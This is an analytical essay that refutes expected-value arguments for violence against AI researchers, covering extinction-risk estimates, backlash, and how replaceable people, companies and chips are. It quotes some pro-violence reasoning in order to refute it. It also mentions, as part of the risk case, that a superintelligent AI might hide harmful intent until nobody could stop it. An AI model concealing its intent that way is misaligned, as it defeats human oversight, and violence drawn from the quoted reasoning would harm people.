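# Expected-value arguments for violence against AI research, and why they fail

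## The argument and who makes it

The expected-value argument for violence against AI research is a piece of moral arithmetic that circulates in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI may kill every human being, the argument runs, and so the deaths to expect from it are enormous. Next to them, any harm done by attacking the people who build it is small. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% multiplies it by the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive:

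0.10 × 8,300,000,000 = 830,000,000 expected deaths

One death or one burned building seems tiny next to 830 million, and the argument is persuasive only because of that contrast. It is a bad argument, but anyone who finds it persuasive deserves an explanation of which steps fail.

### What the multiplication means

An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a $5 raffle ticket carries a 1% chance of a $300 prize. The buyer has a 1% chance of ending up $295 richer and a 99% chance of ending up $5 poorer, so the ticket's expected value is 0.01 × $295 − 0.99 × $5 = −$2. This is the average result per ticket over many tickets, and a person can use it to compare the raffle with other uses of the money, such as keeping it.

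The 830 million is also an average, not a prediction of how many people AI will kill. The sum simplifies the possibilities to two futures, one in which AI kills all 8.3 billion people and one in which it kills nobody, and weights them by their probabilities. Unlike the raffle, this gamble can't be repeated, so its outcomes can't average out to that figure. That alone doesn't refute the argument, since a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a single patient reasons in much the same way.

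An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. The extinction probability, p, is a person's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans. Insiders usually call it p(doom), but they use the term loosely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The review *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this ambiguity among the reasons experts' figures are hard to compare, along with many experts' failure to give a time frame. A future in which machines run everything and people survive without control would be a catastrophe, but it would not involve 8.3 billion deaths, so a p(doom) that includes it is too high to multiply by the world's population when estimating expected deaths.

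### Why some researchers fear extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on making AI systems pursue what people want), backed him in public: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). These estimates used to stay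 among specialists. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), so a great many people now have a probability to use in an expected-value calculation.

The fear starts from how engineers make these systems. They write a fairly small program that adjusts the hundreds of billions of numbers in a modern AI model until the model behaves as they want, and nobody can read off from those numbers everything the model will do. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, argues from this that some methods for controlling a weaker system will fail on one much smarter than its makers. Engineers normally find such failures by trial and error. With a superintelligence they may not get a second try, because a system that meant harm would have reason to hide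 its intent until nobody could stop it.

Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rests on three explicit premises, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The argument depends most on the second premise, which doesn't require the AI to hate people, only to have goals that leave no room for them. Other researchers worry as much about people using powerful AI to make biological weapons.

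Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports those results alongside a new experiment that put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered tightly around 10%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, so a person who asks a chatbot for the probability will see an apparent agreement that human experts have never reached. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam reported the result in *Are AI researchers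 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

The uncertainty about p is not enough to defeat the argument. At the survey's median of 5%, the multiplication gives 415 million expected deaths. At one chance in a thousand, a figure that many people who scoff at AI doom might accept, it still gives 8.3 million. Anyone who tries to defeat the argument by disputing p has to show that p is almost zero. But if the argument fails at some other step, a person who puts p at 90% has no better case for violence than a person who puts it at 1%.

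### Three groups who voice it

Many people think p is substantial. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The people who voice the argument for violence are a different and much more varied group, and they have different aims in voicing it.

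A few people seem to endorse the argument, but the written evidence is thin and consists largely of readers' comments. Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay against violence, shortly after the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. One commenter on the essay wrote that people with no other recourse can be expected to act in self-defence, and declined to hope that all of them would hold back. A reader of another essay against violence, *Terrorism is bad actually*, wondered whether it might at least gain one's family "a month or two of normalcy". Neither commenter calculated an expected value. The first appealed to a right of self-defence and the second to a little extra time and a dignified defeat, so even the most sympathetic remarks are poor examples of the expected-value argument.

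An attack on technology does not by itself show that the attacker accepted the expected-value argument. People have long attacked technology without any theory of superintelligence. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a slow escalation of anti-technology violence and lists several incidents from the same spring. Reports or allegations tied one to a dispute over building a data centre and others to anarchist or anti-civilisation beliefs.

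Others ask, more or less in earnest, why the argument is wrong. They turn up on forums such as LessWrong, where people have discussed AI risk for many years. The user who posted *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* thought that violence looked like "the logical conclusion of their worldview", the worldview being that of Yudkowsky and those who agree with him, and wanted to know why they would not entertain it. The author of *taking political violence seriously*, another LessWrong post, recounts a conversation with a frightened friend and reconstructs the friend's reasoning in steps:

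1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. If so, the result will almost certainly be terrible for humanity.
3. People should do everything they can to stop something terrible.
4. Violence stops things, because the public starts to take the problem seriously and the builders become too scared to go on.
5. So people who believe that superintelligence is coming should turn to violence.

The friend did not want to accept step 5, so they denied step 1, claiming that superintelligence must be impossible. This reasoning is mistaken whether or not superintelligence is possible, because the horror of a conclusion is not evidence about what engineers can build. The weak steps are step 3, which leaves no act off limits, and step 4, which is a claim about politics and human behaviour that the friend had not tested.

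The same author then gives the expected-value version of the argument, asking whether "even a 1% chance of human extinction" would outweigh the deaths of some millions of researchers. One per cent of 8.3 billion people is 83 million, so by simple multiplication it would. The author thinks violence is both immoral and impractical, but raises the question because a flat condemnation, however sincere, gives someone like the friend nothing to reason with. That seems right, because people in this position have usually heard that violence is wrong but haven't been shown the error in the calculation.

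Critics of the AI safety movement use the argument in a third way, as a reason to distrust anyone who talks about extinction. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a polemic that appeared after the April attack, is a clear example. Its target is the consistent utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total good and harm they produce. The article contends that if such a person accepts a non-trivial p, "the math" leads to conclusions that should alarm everybody else, and that the movement has therefore built an ideology "with no logical ceiling on justified action". It grants that the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and appeared to mean it, but treats this as irrelevant. Its author does not want anyone to act on the argument, but uses it to accuse the movement of inconsistency, claiming that anyone who truly believed AI could cause extinction would use violence.

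These critics are the most visible of the three groups in print. One person who answered the LessWrong question had often heard people claim that others' views implied the argument, but had "never actually heard someone actually advance this argument sincerely". Yudkowsky likewise finds that the people who insist on the link between fear of extinction and violence are usually not the ones who fear extinction. Both have an interest in saying so, Yudkowsky especially, and one forum user's experience is a small sample. Still, full statements of the argument by people who accept its conclusion are hard to find, unlike statements by people who ascribe it to others.

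However, public statements are a poor guide to how many people have privately made the expected-value calculation and been tempted by violence. Another answerer on LessWrong pointed out that a person who favoured violence would probably not want to discuss it on a well-known public website. Planning it with others is also a crime, which is another reason to keep quiet.

### Which acts count as violence

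The word "violence" can cover very different things. The LessWrong questioner wanted it to include efforts to disrupt AI progress in general, such as coordinated cyberattacks. Yudkowsky begins with P. J. O'Rourke's quip that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, which would make every law a kind of violence.

The argument concerns private violence, meaning force used against people or property by individuals or groups without legal authority. Such violence includes killing or injuring a researcher, an executive or a guard, and destroying property, for instance by setting fire to a building or wrecking equipment. Harming a person is plainly worse than damaging a machine, but the bare multiplication obscures even that difference, because both harms look negligible next to 830 million expected deaths.

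Several other things fall outside the term, though people sometimes lump them in:

- passing laws that restrict AI, and enforcing them through police and courts
- enforcing a treaty between states, even where the treaty provides for military force as a last resort
- lawsuits, lobbying and harsh public criticism
- peaceful protest
- hunger strikes, in which protesters risk their own health and use force on nobody else

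Laws and treaties rest on force, as O'Rourke's line suggests. Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on superintelligence backed by state power, says so openly. In his account, lawful force differs from private violence because it comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so anyone who follows the rules can avoid it. The target of private violence has no such assurance. Someone might think a proposed treaty reckless or its enforcement too dangerous, but that is an objection to a policy and has no bearing on whether an individual may attack somebody.

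### What a careful judge has to ask

If we assume for now that p is 10%, six questions remain. It helps to take them in order, because the early ones are about what an attack would do and the later ones are about what a person may conclude from that. If the answer to the last question is no, the attack is wrong even if every earlier answer favours it.

1. Does the sum include every term? The multiplication gives the size of the danger. It contains no act at all, and so no figure for what an attack would change or for the harm it would do.
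2. Would the act slow AI? Many companies in several countries are building it, and they can replace people and buildings.
3. What would follow? The public, governments and the companies themselves would all respond to an attack, and so would everyone who had been working on the problem by lawful means.
4. Does a tiny chance suffice? Suppose the act had one chance in a billion of saving everyone. One billionth of 8.3 billion is still more than eight lives, and a determined reasoner may say that eight is more than one.
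5. Can the reasoner be trusted? The person doing this sum is often frightened and alone with it, and chooses every number that goes in.
6. Is the act permissible? Researchers and guards are people with claims of their own, and it may be wrong to kill or injure them even when a correct sum comes out in favour.

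## Writing out the whole calculation

Getting from 830 million expected deaths to a case for attacking somebody takes several more premises, which people who voice the argument usually leave unsaid. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. There is some probability, p, that AI will kill everyone.
2. The expected deaths therefore come to p × 8.3 billion.
3. An attack on the people who build AI would kill or injure far fewer people than that.
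4. It is right to do something harmful if it prevents more harm than it causes.
5. So it is right to attack the people who build AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 4 is about the harm an act prevents, but premises 1 to 3 only compare the number of deaths at stake with the number an attack would cause. None of them is about whether an attack would prevent the deaths at stake. Similarly, the fact that heart disease kills millions of people every year isn't evidence that a particular pill works.

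The argument needs a further premise, that the attack would prevent enough of those expected deaths to outweigh the harm it does. One answer in *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* supplies it by imagining a case where violence "would prevent progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). With that premise the argument is at least coherent, the answerer writes, and this is the premise Yudkowsky rejects. Premise 4 is disputable too, since many people think some acts are wrong even when they would bring better results. But anyone drawn to the argument already accepts premise 4, so it makes sense to grant it for now and check whether the calculation gives the result they expect.

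### From the stakes to the act

What an act achieves is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Let p be the extinction probability if nobody carries out the attack, and q the extinction probability if somebody does. Then:

expected deaths without the attack = population × p

expected deaths with the attack = population × q + direct harm

Subtracting the deaths with the attack from the deaths without it gives the number of lives the attack saves on average:

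value of act = population × (p − q) − direct harm

The part in brackets is the change in risk, which is the probability of extinction without the act minus the probability with it. If it is negative, the act makes extinction more likely. Direct harm is the harm the attack does to its victims, counted here in deaths to keep the units the same. A fuller account would add injuries, grief and the fear of people who worry they could be next.

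In this formula, p affects the result only through its difference from q. If the probability of extinction is 10% both without the attack (p) and with it (q), the attack doesn't change the risk and only its direct harm remains. Someone who multiplies the population by p alone assumes that q is zero, meaning that one attack would end all danger of extinction from AI, which few people would defend if they saw it written down.

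An attack could move the extinction probability in either direction, so the change in risk has two parts:

change in risk = (chance of success × reduction in risk) − (chance of backlash × increase in risk)

The act succeeds only if it makes extinction less likely. Burning down a building or frightening an executive into resigning counts only if humanity is safer as a result. The amount of damage is a poor guide to how much the risk falls. In his April essay, Yudkowsky argues that blocking one coal power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because the other 95% of the research would lead to the same outcome slightly later.

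Backlash is harm to a cause that follows from violence done in its name. *You can’t trust violence*, a LessWrong post written after the attack on Altman's home, lists several ways this could happen: critics could discredit the whole movement, governments could crack down on dissent, and AI could become a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder. If a credible movement, open dissent, public oversight or international cooperation would have helped people survive AI, losing it raises the probability of extinction.

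An attack can both succeed and cause a backlash. It might delay one company and also wreck the chances of a treaty. The formula still holds as long as the two effects on risk can be added together, because it weights each effect by its own probability.

People tend to leave out the backlash term, perhaps because they think of an act's consequences as the direct and intended ones. Expected value covers all possible outcomes, including those the attacker would regret. People who assess peaceful projects already count unwanted outcomes. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a software tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by their effect on total welfare. In one set of figures from the tool, a project against existential risk had a 97.3% chance of changing nothing and, if it did change something, a 30% chance of making matters worse.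 If an evaluator allows for that much risk of harm in well-meant, lawful work, an arsonist can hardly assume that an attack has no chance of making matters worse.

### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. Nobody has measured any of them. Suppose the extinction probability is 10%, and someone considers an attack that has:

- a 0.1% chance of lowering the extinction probability by one percentage point
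- a 20% chance of causing a backlash that raises it by 0.1 percentage points

Violence here has a 0.001 probability of lowering the extinction risk by 1 percentage point, so the expected reduction is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 points. It has a 0.20 probability of raising the risk by 0.1 points, so the expected increase is 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 points. The net effect is an increase of 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019 points, which raises the probability of extinction from 10% to 10.019%. This may sound like a good bet to a desperate person because the possible benefit is ten times as large as the possible damage, but the damage is 200 times as likely.

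On these figures, the attack adds about 1.6 million expected deaths (0.019% of 8.3 billion people), not counting the people it kills directly.

If the same attack carried no risk of backlash, it would save 83,000 expected lives, and someone who accepts premise 4 would call it justified. Everything depends on the backlash term, so it is worth asking how small that term has to be. The attack breaks even, leaving aside the direct harm, when

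chance of backlash × increase in risk = chance of success × reduction in risk

With the increase still at 0.1 points, the two sides are equal when the chance of backlash is 1%. The table shows the result for several values, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of backlash | Change in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.001 | 83,000 saved |
| 0.5% | +0.0005 | 41,500 saved |
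| 1% | 0 | none |
| 5% | −0.004 | 332,000 lost |
| 20% | −0.019 | about 1.6 million lost |

To think this attack worthwhile, a person would have to be more than 99% sure that it would not lower humanity's chance of surviving AI by a tenth of a percentage point. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of how governments, companies and the public in several countries would react.

A defender of the attack can choose other numbers. With a 10% chance of cutting the extinction probability by five points, the expected reduction is half a point, and even a certain backlash of 0.1 points would not cancel it. The formula can't rule out those figures, but the defender has to establish that a single attack has a one-in-ten chance of reducing the risk that much when many companies are building the technology at once. That requires evidence about whether attacks slow AI development and how people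 respond to them.

There is also a general reason to expect the calculation to come out against violence. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a LessWrong post about how to act when the odds look terrible, observed that it is much easier to think of a plan that will do huge damage than one that will solve the problem. Solving it requires many people to get many things right, and a frightened person with no special knowledge can quickly spoil some of those things.

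### Why higher stakes don't help

The formula multiplies the whole change in risk by the population, so a larger population magnifies a harmful effect as much as a helpful one. Some people also count future generations, which could make the number at stake thousands of times larger. If the population in the example were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would grow from 1.6 million lives to 1.6 billion.

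Comparing one death with hundreds of millions doesn't settle whether an attack is justified, because the attack could also make extinction more likely. If the stakes are large enough to make one death negligible, even a tiny increase in the probability of extinction would outweigh almost anything else the attack might do. The calculation then depends only on whether the attack raises or lowers that probability, which can't be inferred from the size of the stakes.

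Raising p, the probability of extinction, doesn't rescue the argument either. After the April attack, thezvi collected posts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, and several of the people quoted there go straight from believing that extinction is likely to endorsing violence. One claims that if AI leaders will probably bring about human extinction, then "assassinations are clearly justified", but never says what killing them would change. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, whom thezvi also quotes, answers this reasoning: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

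Yudkowsky makes the same point by asking how certain a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. He offers 10%, 50% and 99.9%, and answers that it makes no difference, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In the formula, p is the chance that the child will die, and the change in risk is zero. Raising p from 10% to 99.9% makes the situation far more terrible, but killing the puppies still does harm and saves no lives, because any number of lives multiplied by zero is zero.

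The comparison is too easy because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the people who run AI companies do have some influence on AI, which is probably what a person tempted by violence has in mind. A closer comparison is a parent who believes that fumes from a local factory caused their child's tumour, and who sets fire to the factory. Even if the factory is to blame, the tumour keeps growing, and the parent is now in a police cell instead of at the hospital. The change in risk would be positive only if a single act against the target could stop the danger, and a target can contribute to a danger without that being true.

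p still matters in one case, when an act changes the risk by a proportion. A law that cuts the danger by a tenth, for example, would take a 10% risk to 9% and a 50% risk to 45%, so it would do more good the higher p is. But an act that makes the danger a tenth worse would do more harm the higher p is, so a higher p can't turn a harmful act into a helpful one.

### Doing better than nothing is not enough

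So far the comparison has been between attacking and doing nothing. But people have other options, and someone who judges by expected value should choose whichever option has the highest. An attack with positive expected value would therefore still be the wrong choice if something else would achieve more.

People who work on AI safety have tried to quantify the alternatives. *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures careers in microdooms, or one-in-a-million reductions in existential risk. One estimate assumes that enlarging the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points and that each newcomer would contribute equally, which comes to about 10 microdooms per career. Another allows for differences in how much people achieve, and gives 31 microdooms for the median professional and 269 for someone at the 90th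 percentile.

These estimates are rough guesses, and converting microdooms into lives overstates the result somewhat because existential risk covers more than extinction, but they still allow a comparison. The attack in the example had an expected reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 10 microdooms. Even with no chance of backlash, it would achieve only as much as one average career on the lower estimate, and a third as much as the median career on the higher one. With the 20% chance of backlash included, the attack would be expected to increase risk by 190 microdooms, enough to cancel the work of about six median professionals.

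A defender might suppose that one successful attack would cut the risk by five points. On the same scale, that is half the reduction predicted in the post from making the entire field nearly thirty times larger.

According to another answer to the LessWrong question, individual violence generally brings severe punishment, which prevents any longer-term action. A twenty-year-old who goes to prison loses decades in which they could have done research, campaigned for a law or persuaded other people, so the value of those decades counts against the attack. Not everyone can do safety research, but anyone can write to a representative, join a lawful protest or give money. Even for someone who can't think of anything useful to do, doing nothing is better than an act whose expected result is more deaths.

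### "Nothing to lose"

A more desperate reply is that all this holds for people who think p is 10%, but not for those who think it is close to 100%. On this view, if everyone is going to die anyway, a backlash can't make things worse, so any act with even a tiny chance of working is worth trying.

This is the best reply to the formula because it has some mathematical basis. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an act could raise the risk by up to 90 percentage points if p is 10%, but by at most two if p is 98%. As p rises, the largest possible increase in risk shrinks and the largest possible reduction grows.

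But a 2% chance of survival is still a great deal to lose. Raising the risk of extinction from 98% to 99% adds 83 million expected deaths, as many as raising it from 10% to 11%, and it also halves humanity's chance of survival. Someone who thinks that only a 2% chance remains therefore has an especially strong reason to protect it.

That 2% probably comes from the chance that governments agree to stop, that companies grow more cautious, that researchers find a new method, or that the pessimists are mistaken. An attack could make several of these less likely at once. Suppose it has a 20% chance of eliminating a tenth of the 2%, which would raise the extinction probability from 98% to 98.2%. The expected loss is 0.04 percentage points, or about 3.3 million lives. If the attack has a 0.1% chance of success, success would have to lower the extinction probability from 98% to 58% just to offset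 that loss.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its title from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind should work out which cards would win the game and play as if one of them will come, even if that is unlikely. This risks little in a card game, because a player who was going to lose anyway is no worse off if the long shot fails. landfish, the LessWrong user who wrote the post, expects readers to ask whether the advice encourages violence, and answers that it "doesn't give you license to execute bad plans". The most important point here comes from a commenter, who says that people in the real world, unlike Magic players, can't list their outs, so someone who stakes everything on the one they can see may be ruining others they never noticed.

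Someone who puts p at exactly 100% may mean that everyone will die whatever anybody does. In that case, the attack doesn't change the risk, and its value is minus the direct harm, which includes the loss of whatever time the victim had left. If they instead mean that everyone will die unless they carry out this attack, they are claiming that no treaty, discovery, accident or error in their own reasoning could save humanity, but that one person's violence could.

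A calculation that counts only deaths leaves out the value of time, and one extra day for 8.3 billion people is nearly 23 million years of human life. But an attack meant only to gain time could lose it instead. A frightened company might hurry, and a government that had been considering a halt might drop the idea. An international agreement that held for ten years would gain about 3,650 days. An attack that was certain to gain one day would therefore lose time on average if it cut the chance of such an agreement by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

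The formula also leaves out futures worse than extinction, in which people survive in conditions worse than death. It includes only two outcomes, that everybody lives or that everybody dies. A violent struggle over AI might make these worse futures more likely, for instance if frightened rulers used powerful systems to crush their opponents for good. Suppose an attack shifted 0.01 percentage points of probability from extinction to a future as much worse than death as death is worse than an ordinary life. That would be as bad as 830,000 additional deaths, even though extinction would have become less likely.

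## Would an attack slow AI down?

The attack in the worked example had a 0.1% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Whether a real attack could have such an effect depends on how much losing a person, a building or even a whole company would slow AI development. The main reason to expect very little slowing, given in Yudkowsky's April essay, is that the industry replaces what it loses.

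### The replacement argument

Yudkowsky argues that AI research would continue after each of several possible losses. If the head of a leading AI laboratory tried to shut it down, the parent company would replace that person. If the owners ended the research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips. And if the researcher who was about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different discovery a few months later.

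These cases are more convincing because none of them involves an attack. If AI development would continue even after the people in charge tried to stop it, it would also continue after a stranger hurt one of them.

A lost person or company can be replaced because several things survive the loss, including demand for AI. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to run AI models. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. In a market like that, customers who lose one supplier go to another, and somebody will quickly use any chips that come free.

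Funding for AI would also survive an attack, and investors who lost one company could fund its rivals. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the next bottleneck for the leading companies.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to remove. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights so that, as Krywko explains, other organisations could host and modify the model themselves. Nobody can take back a file that people in many countries have copied, or make thousands of researchers forget how to train the next model.

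Replacing people takes time. A new chief executive has to learn the job, and a company that loses a good team may drop a project. So the argument supports expecting a short delay rather than none. Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though there would be no delay, but he also says that with a little less research humanity would die "after slightly more time".

AI researchers use the same reasoning to excuse their work, saying that somebody else would do it if they quit. Yudkowsky thinks they are right that they would be replaced, whether or not that excuses them. But a resignation can do something that an attack can't. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic probably deprived the company of little labour, but his explanation for leaving reached an enormous audience.

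### Why stopping 5% of research doesn't save 5% of the people

Yudkowsky's comparison with the coal power station depends on how superintelligence would be dangerous. If it is as dangerous as he thinks, a single system anywhere could kill everyone, so reducing research without stopping it entirely wouldn't prevent a share of the deaths.

Stopping 5% of the research would still delay that system, but by less than 5%. Yudkowsky cites the old software engineering joke that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and wait for the same experiments to finish, so losing a few of them slows progress less than proportionally.

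Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people work twice as fast. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true relationship. Losing 5% of the world's AI researchers, which is far more people than any one laboratory's leadership, would reduce the speed to √0.95, or about 97.5% of what it was. If superintelligence was three years away, it would arrive about 28 days late, or less than five days late if the companies filled the empty posts within six months.

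### How far apart the companies are

If several companies are trying to build superintelligence, it arrives when the first of them succeeds. Suppose that three companies would get there after 36, 38 and 41 months. Closing the first would delay superintelligence by two months, while closing either of the others would not delay it at all. Eliminating one company can therefore delay superintelligence by at most the gap between the first and second, and only if the attacker picks the first company in advance. An attacker who picked at random would have a one-in-three chance of causing a two-month delay, for an average delay of about 20 days.

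In late 2026 it would be very hard to pick the winner. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores AI models on a common set of tests, scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on 27 October, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. A day later a new Google model took first place with 59, although only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks after that Google was third again, behind OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it had just released its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

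A company that seems to have fallen behind can also catch up quickly. Google went more than seven months, until the end of September, without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that the model Google then announced scored 23 points more than its predecessor and matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Models with published weights are further behind, but not by much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best such model's score on 3 December and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

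Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months. When Artificial Analysis moved to a new index in October, with more test questions that developers could not have seen, the open-weight models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Three months may therefore understate how far behind these models are.

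Even so, these figures limit how much delay anyone could hope to cause. If every company with a closed model disappeared overnight, the world would still have models as good as the best ones of three to seven months earlier, and people who knew how to improve them. Those people might make slower progress because they could no longer learn from the leaders' products, so the delay could be longer than the gap. But no attack could remove all of those companies, and an attack on one executive or one building would not come close.

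One weakness of this evidence is that all the comparisons use models that the public can see. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so one company could have a secret lead of many months. But outsiders wouldn't know whether such a lead existed or which company had it, so the possibility wouldn't help an attacker choose a target.

### Do some people matter more than others?

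The replacement argument depends on people being interchangeable, and they aren't. Some executives have far more influence on AI than others, and there is some historical evidence that removing a powerful individual can change events.

The best-known study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), compares assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Countries with no attempts would be a poor comparison, because those where somebody tried to kill the leader were probably in trouble already. The study covers 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. After the death of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. In democracies, the leader's death made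 no detectable difference to the country's institutions.

This is good evidence that individuals sometimes matter, but it is poor evidence about AI companies. An autocrat may be the only person holding a system of government together, whereas a company has a board and investors who can appoint a successor the same week. In that respect a company is more like a democracy, where Jones and Olken found no effect. A country also has only one government at a time, while an AI company has rivals who would carry on even if its new leader changed course completely. Jones and Olken also measured changes in political institutions, not the speed of a technology. The 13 points aren't the average effect of an attempt either, because they compare successes with failures and most attempts failed.

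Evidence on the effect of losing researchers comes from natural and accidental deaths. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star died, collaborators published less. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version, and other scientists were unusually likely to cite their work. Many of these outsiders came from other fields and had apparently hesitated to challenge a famous figure. Losing a star changed who did the research and which ideas they pursued, but the research continued.

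Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this to other sciences, especially those that need so much capital that a few large teams dominate. Frontier AI is one of those sciences. An outsider needs more than a good idea to train a frontier model, so newcomers may fill a gap more slowly than they do in biology. But the newcomers in AI would often be rival companies that already have the chips.

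Even if a few people are irreplaceable, some of them may be slowing AI down or making it safer. AI companies employ researchers who work on keeping the systems under human control, and some executives are more willing than others to delay a release or accept regulation. Outsiders can seldom tell what a person argues for in private meetings. The more one individual matters, the worse the result if the attacker has misjudged them.

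### Could fear do what removal can't?

Another version of the objection doesn't depend on removing any particular person. Most people would rather not risk their lives for a job, so an attack on one person might frighten many others into leaving. The fourth step in the reasoning of the frightened friend on LessWrong was that the builders would become too scared to go on.

Some people would probably leave AI companies after an attack. But AI would slow down only if enough of them left in several countries at once, and stayed away while companies offered very high salaries and better protection. The first to leave may be those who already doubt that the work is safe, because they have less reason to put up with danger for its sake than colleagues who think it is the most important project in history. Each company would then have fewer people inclined to object. Nobody has measured this in an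 AI company, but an attacker who counts on fear is assuming it would not happen.

### Attacking equipment instead

Damaging machines instead of hurting people doesn't avoid the replacement argument or the worst of the moral problem. Some people who would never hurt anyone wonder about it because computing power matters to AI and chips have no feelings.

AI companies can move work between sites and rent capacity from one another, so the loss of some equipment doesn't stop a project for long. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world would replace the loss of a twentieth of its AI computing capacity in about 16 days. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown, by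 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Those growth rates might fall if companies had to spend more on protection. But companies that felt threatened could also move their work to places where regulators, journalists and other outsiders would see less of it. For anyone who wants governments to supervise AI, that loss would outweigh the slower growth.

Damaging machines can also harm people. Guards, technicians and firefighters work around them, and large computing providers serve many customers who have nothing to do with AI research, including hospitals and emergency services. An attacker who disrupts a shared system can't know who is relying on it.

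### What a short delay is worth

The remaining objection is that even a few days' delay could be valuable. Everyone would live a little longer, and safety researchers might use the time to find something that works. This is a reasonable point, and a person who cares about extinction shouldn't dismiss a delay just because it is short.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Time helps if researchers learn to control AI faster than companies make it more powerful. A delay at one company gives its rivals no reason to pause, and it interrupts that company's safety research along with everything else. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing. On Emberson's figures, total computing power would double during a seven-month interruption, so the delayed company could make up some of the lost time.

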